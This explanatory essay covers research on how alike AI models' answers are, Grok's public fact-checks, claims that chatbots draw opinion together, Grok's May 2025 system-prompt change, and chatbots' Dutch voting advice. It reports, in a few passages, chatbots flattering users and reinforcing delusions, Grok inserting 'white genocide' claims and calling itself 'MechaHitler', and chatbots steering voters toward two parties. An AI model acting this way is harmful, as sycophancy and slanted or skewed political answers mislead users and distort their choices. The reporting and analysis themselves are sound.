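The design comes from *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), which separates several reasons why two people might give the same answer. An answer has primary salience if it is the first to come to mind. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to come to other people's minds. It has Schelling salience if it stands out as a way to match, as the Eiffel Tower does for a meeting in Paris. Researchers can measure the effect of primary salience by asking people for any answer at all, and then see how much agreement rises when people try to match.

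Ballestero and colleagues applied the same distinction to models. Primary monoculture is how similar models' answers are when nothing depends on whether they match. Strategic monoculture is how models adjust that similarity when they have a reason to match or differ. The researchers asked people and models questions with one of three instructions: give any valid answer, give the same answer as another player, or give a different answer from another player. People recruited online in the United States played with other people for a possible $1 bonus, and models played with models. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, in separate sessions with no shared memory.

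The agreement rate is the probability that two independent answers are the same. For two copies of one model, it is the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's answers. Suppose a model asked to name a city answers Paris 60 percent of the time, Tokyo 30 percent and London 10 percent. Two copies both answer Paris with probability 0.36, Tokyo with 0.09 and London with 0.01, so their agreement rate is 0.46. For two different models, the agreement rate is the sum, over all answers, of the first model's probability times the second's. If the second model answers Paris 20 percent of the time, Tokyo 70 percent and London 10 percent, the two agree with probability 0.12 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.34.

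| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Models gave matching answers far more often than people did because their answers were more alike to begin with. Rewarding matching answers raised agreement by 17 percentage points among people and 14 among copies of a model. Rewarding different answers cut agreement by three quarters among people and by about half among copies of a model.

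Agreement varied widely between models. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an agreement rate of 92 or 93 percent under all three instructions. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched well (75 and 85 percent) and cut their agreement to 11 and 12 percent when rewarded for differing. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when trying to match (79 percent) than when just picking (89 percent). Models that write out their reasoning before answering were better than the others at differing and about as good at matching.

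### Which answers people and models settle on

Models change their answers when they have to match. When asked only to name a positive number, they answered 1 in 5.8 percent of cases, compared with 78.8 percent when they had to match. The share of answers naming E, the most common letter in English text, rose from 7.8 percent to 50.1 percent. Both increases look like Schelling salience, because neither 1 nor E was the models' usual choice.

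People often settled on different answers from the models. When asked to match on a month, 36 percent of people named November, probably because they took part on November 24, 2025. The models were also asked that November, but 51 percent of their answers were January. When asked to match on a city, half the people named New York, while 53 percent of the models' answers were Paris.

Asked to name a car manufacturer, 47 percent of the people who were trying to match said Ford and 23 percent said Toyota, while 97.8 percent of the models' answers were Toyota. The agreement formula, applied to the five most common answers on each side, implies that two people would match about 30 percent of the time, two models about 96 percent, and a person and a model about 23 percent.

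When differing was rewarded, the models chose more obscure answers but still often chose the same ones. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up 16.6 percent of the models' city choices, whereas no city made up more than 3.3 percent of people's. The letter Q made up 32.7 percent of the models' letter choices. Their written reasoning usually included the sensible strategy of avoiding obvious answers and looking for a rare one, but two copies of a model that look in the same way are likely to find the same rare answer.

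### Ways to make copies differ

Two identical players can reliably make different choices only if they choose at random or something sets them apart. Random choice works well when there are many options. Two players who each draw one of the 12 months at random will differ 11 times out of 12, without knowing anything about each other. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt will never differ from a copy given that prompt.

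Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of adding variety. As the table shows, pairing different models reduced agreement under all three instructions, which helped when the goal was to differ and hurt when it was to match. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, had the same trade-off. The lowest settings raised agreement significantly under every instruction. The highest settings lowered it, but the change was not statistically significant, and people were still better at differing and models better at matching.

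The researchers also gave models personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. Copies of a model then behaved more like people but were still much worse than people at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas reduced matching without improving differing. Telling a model that the other player was using an identical copy of it had no significant effect on average, though it made models that do not reason at length better at differing.

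The researchers got better results by asking each model to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for months and letters, and then pick one from its own list at random. Agreement between copies of the same model fell from 27 percent to 12, and agreement between different models fell from 9 percent to 4. This rules out a shortage of answers as the cause of the crowding. But truly random draws from the same lists would have agreed only about 2 percent of the time, so the models still favoured some answers. Someone who wants an unusual choice would do better to ask for the list and draw from it with a random-number generator.

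### Where models miss what people find obvious

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a study published in 2010. The main comparison pooled seven models with downloadable weights from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When simply asked to pick an option, these models agreed more often than people did. When asked to match a partner's choice, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

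The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on how people live. When the options were five times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize, people chose money and matched 87 percent of the time, while the models most often chose chocolate and matched 54 percent. People favoured Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, but the models tended to take whichever option came first, which does not help them match a partner who sees the list in another order.

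Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham raised their rate of matching on times of the week to about 95 percent, with nearly all matches on Saturday night. The same prompt did not help with the list of places that included Florida. When the researchers told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. That instruction helps a model match another model that has also received it, but not a person who has chosen Florida. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably improve matching either. With the Nottingham prompt and its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often picked 1978 from a list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league then, while people guessing a partner's choice mostly picked 2000.

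Aharon and colleagues also combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On their agreement scale, where random choice would score 1, people trying to match had scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Adding the model's answers lowered these scores by 0.54 and 0.87, respectively, but by only 0.09 and 0.49 with a prompt about the partner's city. Together with the car question, this suggests that a model can coordinate very well with another model but poorly with a person.

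Models from different companies also have trouble matching when a question is vague. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a forum post, describes a small experiment with one leading model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. Average scores per prompt ranged from 1.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.84 for GPT-5. Pairs of models agreed about 43 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for different models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

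All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor American town. But Grok 4 answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others said "dog" or "cat", and it named itself when asked for an AI model. The author chose some prompts because they had no obvious answer and counted only exact matches, so the score probably understates how well these models would do on practical questions. The experiment did not include human players for comparison or test how the models answered when they weren't trying to match.

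### Newer models and limited capacity

These experiments mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 11 smaller models with downloadable weights. Copies of the same model played one-round games against each other and were told that they were copies. The researchers scored the results from −1 (the worst possible joint outcome) to 1 (the best), with 0 for the least rewarding Nash equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

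In games that reward players for choosing differently, several of the small models scored below −0.5 because their copies kept choosing the same option. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, so not all language models have this weakness. It isn't clear how Luna's copies managed to choose differently. Two players with identical information would normally have to rely on chance, and Sinishaw and colleagues write that nothing distinguished the copies. But they also describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model could use those labels to divide the options. Users of an assistant have no such labels. In games with four or more players, most of the small models did poorly when there were three options, and the researchers left out the two newer models because of the cost.

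In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied groups of three or four models that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two of them. A model scored a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there was not. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. If each model had used the resource at random, just often enough to fill it on average, overloads would have occurred in 26 percent of rounds with three models and one place, and 31 percent with four models and two places.

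That benchmark is demanding because it assumes players hold back for the good of the group. Selfish players choosing at random would, in equilibrium, overload the resource in 50 and 57 percent of rounds in the same two settings. The smaller models did about as badly as these selfish players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. The comparison by size is uncertain because other conditions also varied between runs.

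### When people let an assistant choose

In all these experiments, the models made the choices themselves. None of the experiments included people who asked an assistant for a suggestion and then acted on it, so any conclusion about users is an inference. People may ask for several suggestions, reject the first, or mention details that change the reply.

Comscore's figures for June suggest that two people use the same assistant a little over a third of the time. Based on this and Ballestero and colleagues' agreement rates, a rough estimate is that two strangers trying to match would succeed about 60 percent of the time if both asked an assistant, compared with 31 percent on their own. This could help people choose a meeting place, or help two teams choose a shared file format without conferring. But if only one person asks, the results on cars and the mixed groups suggest that the two may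 match less often than if neither had asked.

When people do better by choosing differently, the relevant figures are probably those for merely picking, because few users tell an assistant that thousands of others are asking the same thing. On those figures, two people who each asked for a suggestion would get the same one about 44 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for two people choosing for themselves. Doctoral students who asked for a neglected research topic could therefore start on the same one. However, the figures come from questions like "name a city", and a detailed question about someone's own research would probably produce more varied replies.

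Employers can also share a tool when they assess job applications. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can hire worse people overall by sharing an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. In their model, each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses the algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire one person each in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

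Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. (Errors follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor.) If both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 1.47 on average and the second 1.00. If both use their own rankings, the first is worth 1.43 and the second 1.05. The second firm benefits from independent rankings because it often gets its own first choice, instead of the second choice on a shared list. The total is 2.48 with independent rankings and 2.47 with the algorithm, but both firms adopt the algorithm because each does better by using it whatever the other does.

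The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 61 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But a small loss in the total quality of hires can still be serious for individuals. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks too low may be shut out by every employer that uses it.

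People who lose by choosing what others choose also have a reason to change their behaviour. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses the word game Scattergories, where players name something in a category that begins with a given letter and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who sees a rival using ChatGPT may do better with another assistant, even a less accurate one. The lower agreement between different models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment supports this. In Raghavan's model, stronger competition leads to more varied answers, though still less varied than would be best for the group. The model assumes that players know they are competing with others who want the same thing. Someone who asks an assistant for a quiet route may not realize this.

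## Grok's public replies and the claim that chatbots draw opinion together

Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply in public as well as in private, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT a question sees the reply on her own screen. Since March 2025, people on the social network X (formerly Twitter) have been able to tag Grok beneath a post, often with the words "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts its answer in the same thread. Everyone reading the thread, including the post's author and the person who doubts it, can see the answer and knows that the others can see it too. This is the clearest case of a chatbot's answer becoming common knowledge, though usually among very few people.

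### One answer for both sides of an argument

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes a thread on X about the killing of Renee Good. An agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot her while she was driving her car in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026. (The essay gives the year as 2025, but it compares Grok with GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025.) The investor Paul Graham, a critic of President Trump whom many on the technology industry's right respect, commented on the killing, and some of them attacked him for it. One person in the thread then asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, another asked whether the agent was justified in using lethal force, and Grok answered no to both.

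According to Matthews, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give similar answers with a few more caveats. The thread shows a bot giving both sides an answer that one side disliked, even though the bot's owner had backed Trump, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Video can help answer the first question, which is about what happened, but the second is partly legal and moral, so people may disagree on it even when they accept the same facts.

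Few of Grok's replies have an audience like Graham's. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests and replies from the first three months of the service. Four fifths of the requests came in existing threads, and Grok typically replied within three minutes. The median reply appeared on screen only 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies, so a typical answer reaches at most a few dozen people besides the person who asked.

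A Grok reply can have a much larger effect if somebody prominent repeats it. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* reports that after the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration, Grok gave wrong answers about television footage of the crowds, and US politicians based widely shared posts on them. Grok also often gives readers little evidence for its answers. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) found that in a sample from January and February 2026, only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

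X has a second system of public correction, Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and X displays a note beneath the post once contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Everyone who sees the post can see the note, so it is more public than a reply from Grok further down the thread. But notes are slow and rare. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first helpful note typically arrived 21 hours after the post. In Wack and Warren's main sample, which consisted of posts that users had asked Grok about, only 3.3 percent of posts ever displayed a note.

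Grok may also be drawing volunteers' effort away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared Community Notes activity after Grok's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. Within three months, requests, contributors, new notes and ratings had all fallen below the projection. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok did not attract significantly more or fewer notes that contributors rated helpful. Both findings could be true if Grok reduced interest in Community Notes across the platform, but neither proves that it did.

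### How far the bots agree

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyzes 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. (The figure in a revised version is 1,555,275.) Users sent the requests to Grok or to the X bot of Perplexity, a rival assistant, and they made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. On posts that both bots rated, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements.

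The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, both significantly less than the 64 percent agreement among the fact-checkers. The versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their agreement was not significantly below 64 percent.

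The gap nearly disappears in the revised version, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren cite agreement of 57.9 percent for Grok-3 and 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers, but do not say whether the first figure refers to the public bot. None of these percentages measures accuracy. The fact-checkers gave different ratings to about two posts in five, so many of the posts probably mix true and false statements or are too vague to have one right answer.

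In a later comparison, Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model posts that Grok had already rated. Among the posts it could resolve, the model agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. These figures are much higher than the earlier 52.6 percent, but they don't show that the bots have become more alike, because they exclude posts that Grok rated as mixed, on which milder disagreements are likely. The two models still contradicted each other on 16 to 20 percent of the posts compared.

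Grok can also give conflicting answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found inaccurate answers and contradictions. Breaking news is hard for any fact-checker because reliable reports may not exist yet. Many people still want an answer immediately, and those who ask in separate threads may get different public verdicts.

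### Whether both parties accept the referee

Grok can settle an argument only if both sides trust it, and one good sign is that neither side can count on its support. Grok rated 19,042 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample either true or false, and 51.4 percent of those ratings were true. A survey of 1,000 American adults suggests that the public expects roughly this balance, since the median respondent put the share rated true between 45 and 54 percent.

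Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had done in earlier research. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

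Renault and colleagues then tested the effect of the answers in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a fact-check from a language model made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which did not happen with Perplexity. Because the name is always visible on X, it may affect whether a Democrat and a Republican in an argument both accept the answer.

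People can also avoid a chatbot whose fact-checks they don't want by choosing another. In one of the two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), most participants who could choose a fact-checking bot chose one whose politics matched their own. Bots that labelled headlines correctly still raised trust in true news and lowered trust in false news among both liberals and conservatives. So people who choose different bots may still move toward the same facts if the bots are right.

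### The case for convergence

Matthews draws a broader conclusion from threads like the one about Minneapolis. He divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which push a population's views of reality apart, and converging ones, which bring them together. The printing press was a diverging technology in sixteenth-century Europe because it spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions. Social media is also diverging, since it shows each user different posts. American network television was a converging technology. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of three newscasts with a similar approach.

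Matthews expects language models to work more like television. Companies train them on very similar text, and a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. He also cites an OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for information or advice rather than getting a task done.

The philosopher Dan Williams built on this argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the essay's main claim, that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media had shifted it to the general public. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to opinions common outside the elite and by making it easier to organize around them. He compares chatbots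 to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to collect facts and explain them to citizens and officials.

Commercial incentives may also lead chatbots to draw opinion together. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI companies build their models mainly for lawyers, bankers and other professionals, who need accurate answers, whereas social media companies profit from holding people's attention.

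Matthews and Williams claim that chatbots will bring people's beliefs closer together and that those beliefs will move toward expert opinion. The first claim could be true without the second if the chatbots shared a mistake or their owners pushed them all in one direction.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested these ideas in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), using the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions. According to Hvylya, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from the survey several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using YouGov polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

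All the chatbots moved the simulated users away from extreme positions. Grok moved conversations slightly toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

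In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch objected to how Burn-Murdoch had calculated these movements. Burn-Murdoch had taken a weighted average, with 80 percent of the weight on the user's original opinion and 20 percent on the chatbot's reply. The study he cited in support had tested models instructed to persuade people, and ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions. Rosen-Birch also saw no reason to assume that simulated users respond as real people do.

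Separate chatbots for left and right weaken the convergence but don't reverse it, as long as the chatbots' replies are closer together than their users' opinions. Suppose that opinions run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and that two users start at −8 and 8. If a chatbot replies at −1 to both, and each user moves a fifth of the way toward the reply, they end at −6.6 and 6.2. The gap between them shrinks from 16 to 12.8, a fall of 20 percent. If the right-wing user asks Grok instead, and Grok replies at 2, she ends at 6.8 and the gap is 13.4.

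The 20 percent weight changes the size of the effect but not its direction. With a weight of 2 percent, the gap would still shrink, but only from 16 to 15.7. Burn-Murdoch's method therefore gives useful evidence about where chatbots' replies fall, but very little about how far real opinions will move. It also assumes that people move toward what they read. Some people, such as partisans using Grok, might react against an unwelcome reply, and opinions could then move apart.

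Other evidence on how people respond is mixed. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, mentions a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in which people who discussed political issues with chatbots tended to moderate their views. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by contrast, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will keep consuming little political news and public opinion is hard to change for long.

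Also, chatbots still take up a small part of people's time online, 2.9 percent according to a study cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But Carnegie also cites a poll in which 39 percent of US voters said they were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

### Flattery and personalization

Rosen-Birch's other main objection is that chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and flatter them. A chatbot that tells everyone they are right gives different answers to different people, so it doesn't draw their opinions together. He accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring this, which isn't quite fair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners on both sides received moderating replies even when the chatbot knew their politics.

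In the example above, a chatbot that replied from halfway between its own position and each user's would reply at −4.5 to one and 3.5 to the other. The gap between the users would fall by 10 percent instead of 20. A chatbot that agreed completely with each user would leave the gap unchanged, and one that encouraged users to take more extreme positions would widen it.

That last possibility is real for some people. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts Burn-Murdoch's article with reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to reinforce users' delusions. Matthews says sycophancy is the main reason he isn't confident in his own prediction. He suspects that delusional spirals affect a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that the prospect of large payouts to people harmed is pushing companies to reduce the problem. Burn-Murdoch's test provides little evidence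 about such cases because his simulated users didn't have months of earlier conversations for a chatbot to draw on.

Personalization doesn't have to lead people to different conclusions. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale, saw three responses and could then revise their rating. In the control group, all three came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one came from a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told the bot whether the statement was true, and it adapted its argument to the news sources and style of reasoning the participant was likely to prefer.

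Participants with a bot moved 0.35 points toward the truth on average, compared with 0.1 in the control group. In later rounds they could choose whom to follow, and 70 percent followed the bot at least once. Each person received a different argument for the same conclusion. The experiment doesn't show whether personalization helped, because no group received a bot with a standard message. More importantly, researchers gave the bot the right answer, which they don't do for ordinary assistants.

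Proma and colleagues also report that participants with a bot went on to follow more accurate people. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. Part of this difference probably comes from the calculation, which left out the most accurate source that each participant followed. For example, a control participant who followed people scoring 1, 2 and 3 would get an average of 2.5, because the person scoring 1 was left out. A participant who followed the bot and people scoring 1 and 3 would get an average of 2, because only the bot was left out. Yet the people followed by each participant were equally accurate on average.

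### What the television consensus left out

Supporters of the convergence theory acknowledge that the age of network television had faults. The newscasts relied on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for large institutions, so viewers heard a narrow range of opinion. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in the South. Within a few years, Smith could say the same things on air because opinion in the country and in newsrooms had changed. Mihm thinks the broadcast consensus reduced polarization but pushed dissenters to the margins, and he expects chatbots to favour conventional wisdom in the same way.

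Television news was also common knowledge, unlike private chatbot replies. When the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite came out against the Vietnam War, each viewer could assume that her neighbours had heard about it. Grok's replies on X are public too, but few have an audience nearly as large.

### The prompt change of May 2025

In mid-May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X had asked about something else. The phrase refers to the unfounded claim that white South Africans are the target of a genocide. The Sun Malaysia reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". In a statement on X, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated its internal policies. The company did not name the person responsible.

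The modification changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before each conversation and that the model processes along with the user's question. Because every user's conversation starts with the same instructions, one edit can change all of a chatbot's later replies without retraining the model. A similar change at a television network would have needed the cooperation of many editors and reporters.

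Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the news agency AFP that she was especially concerned about how Grok had handled very sensitive requests after receiving instructions to give pre-authorized answers. The episode is a direct problem for Williams's half of the convergence theory because, for a short time, a very large number of people received similar replies that had nothing to do with expert opinion.

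People noticed the fault quickly, partly because Grok's replies were public. Anyone could open its account and see the same subject come up repeatedly in unrelated threads. If a private assistant had done this, each user would have seen one strange reply and might have dismissed it as a random glitch. The fault was also easier to notice because the edit was so crude. An instruction that slanted Grok's answers only when somebody asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot, because each reply would have looked relevant.

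xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and that a team would watch for problems around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, provided that the published text is the one in use. These measures didn't prevent a worse failure that July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts.

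Outsiders would have to compare many replies to find a subtler slant, and this is easier with Grok than with most assistants. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that people most often ask Grok to fact-check in English. It shows the median reply for each post and whether volunteers have proposed or attached a Community Note. To study ChatGPT or Gemini this way, researchers usually have to send their own test questions or invent simulated users, as Burn-Murdoch did, and they may miss how a chatbot answers people whose earlier conversations it can draw on.

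## Voting advice in the Dutch election of October 2025

The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of AI, tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. It invented voters with known political views and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. Eight days before the election, it published the results and warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

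### How the authority tested the chatbots

Many Dutch voters already use online voting aids, and the authority took the two best-known ones, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, as its benchmark. According to Euronews's *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?* (2025), these tools ask 30 questions and identify the party closest to the user's answers. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority used such tools to create profiles of invented voters. It then gave these profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral.

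Euronews reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would be 3,000 for the 15 parties with seats. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. It also reports that the chatbots had to name the three parties that matched best.

The four chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56 percent of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). These were the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 percent. If all four gave the same number of recommendations, the other three must have averaged about 48 percent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of first places at 30 percent and that of GroenLinks-PvdA at 25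 percent.

The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK first, even when a profile exactly matched one of these parties. The published percentages also imply a minimum error rate. If every party had the same number of profiles, only 2 in 15, or 13 percent, matched the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. Even if the chatbots placed all of those correctly, at least 43 percent of recommendations named one of these two parties for a profile that matched another party. That is about half of the profiles that matched other parties, and more than three quarters for the chatbot with the 80 percent figure.

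Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the authority, told Euronews that language models are statistical machines, so it isn't surprising that they pick a party that fits the user's side of the spectrum and seems a safe choice. They may also fail to distinguish parties with similar views. But prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

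The benchmark is an imperfect measure of whom somebody should vote for, because voters also care about things that 30 policy questions leave out, such as whether they trust a party's leader. But the chatbots received only the profiles, so they had no such information to justify recommending another party for a CDA profile.

### Why the mistakes don't cancel

The chatbots made correlated errors by sending people with different views to the same party. Such errors matter more in an election than the same number of scattered mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has a million voters and ten parties, five on the left and five on the right, each the best match for 100,000 voters. One voter in ten asks a chatbot which party to choose, and half of those follow its advice. That makes 50,000 people, 5,000 from each party's natural supporters.

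Suppose first that the chatbot is wrong for half of the followers and that its mistakes are spread evenly across the other parties. Each party then loses 2,500 votes and gains about 2,500, and the difference is typically only about 50. Although 25,000 people have voted for a party that suits them less well, the result hardly changes.

Now suppose the chatbot favours Party A on the left and Party B on the right. It gives their supporters the right advice but sends half of its other followers to A or B, whichever is on their side of the political spectrum. The number of people who receive wrong advice falls from 25,000 to 20,000, but A and B gain 10,000 votes each and every other party loses 2,500. Together, A and B gain two percentage points, or three seats in a 150-seat parliament like the Dutch one.

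The table shows their combined gain for other shares of voters who ask and follow.

| Voters who ask (invented) | 10% of them follow | 50% follow | All follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points (0.3 seats) | 1 point (1.5 seats) | 2 points (3 seats) |
| 10% | 0.4 points (0.6 seats) | 2 points (3 seats) | 4 points (6 seats) |
| 30% | 1.2 points (1.8 seats) | 6 points (9 seats) | 12 points (18 seats) |

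A larger electorate would not reduce A and B's gain in percentage points. The shift would be hard to notice from the balance between left and right, which stays the same because votes move within each wing.

Voters also make correlated mistakes without chatbots, for instance by overlooking parties they rarely hear about. The chatbots' effect depends on how their errors compare with the ones people would otherwise have made, which the authority did not test. Its results complicate the debate over whether chatbots make people's opinions more alike, because the chatbots concentrated their advice on two parties that are far apart politically.

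### Whether shared advice could help like-minded voters

Concentrating votes on one party can be useful, even if that party is not each voter's best match. In Germany, a party normally needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, so two similar parties with 4 percent each could both win no seats. If a quarter of one party's supporters switched to the other, it would reach 5 percent and their side would be represented. A chatbot could act as a focal point by recommending the same one of the two parties to everyone.

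A quarter is a lot of people, though. If one supporter in ten asked a chatbot and half of those followed its advice, the favoured party would rise only from 4 to 4.2 percent. The same behaviour could more easily harm a party. In the invented example, each less favoured party loses one vote in 40, which would take a party with 5.1 percent down to 4.97 percent and out of parliament.

Few votes are wasted in the Netherlands, because a party needs only about 0.67 percent of the vote to win one of the 150 seats. Dutch voters have a different reason to concentrate their votes, which is that the largest party usually leads the formation of a coalition. The chatbots often recommended the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, the two parties forecast to win the most seats, so their advice often resembled tactical voting advice. But public opinion polls had already made these parties obvious choices for tactical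 voters, and a chatbot's reply is private. Someone who asks which party fits her views may also not want tactical advice, and she cannot tell that she is getting something like it.

### How many voters asked, and whether they followed

The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports, by age, whether Dutch people surveyed before the election said they were likely to use AI for voting advice.

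| Age | Likely | Might | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and older | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

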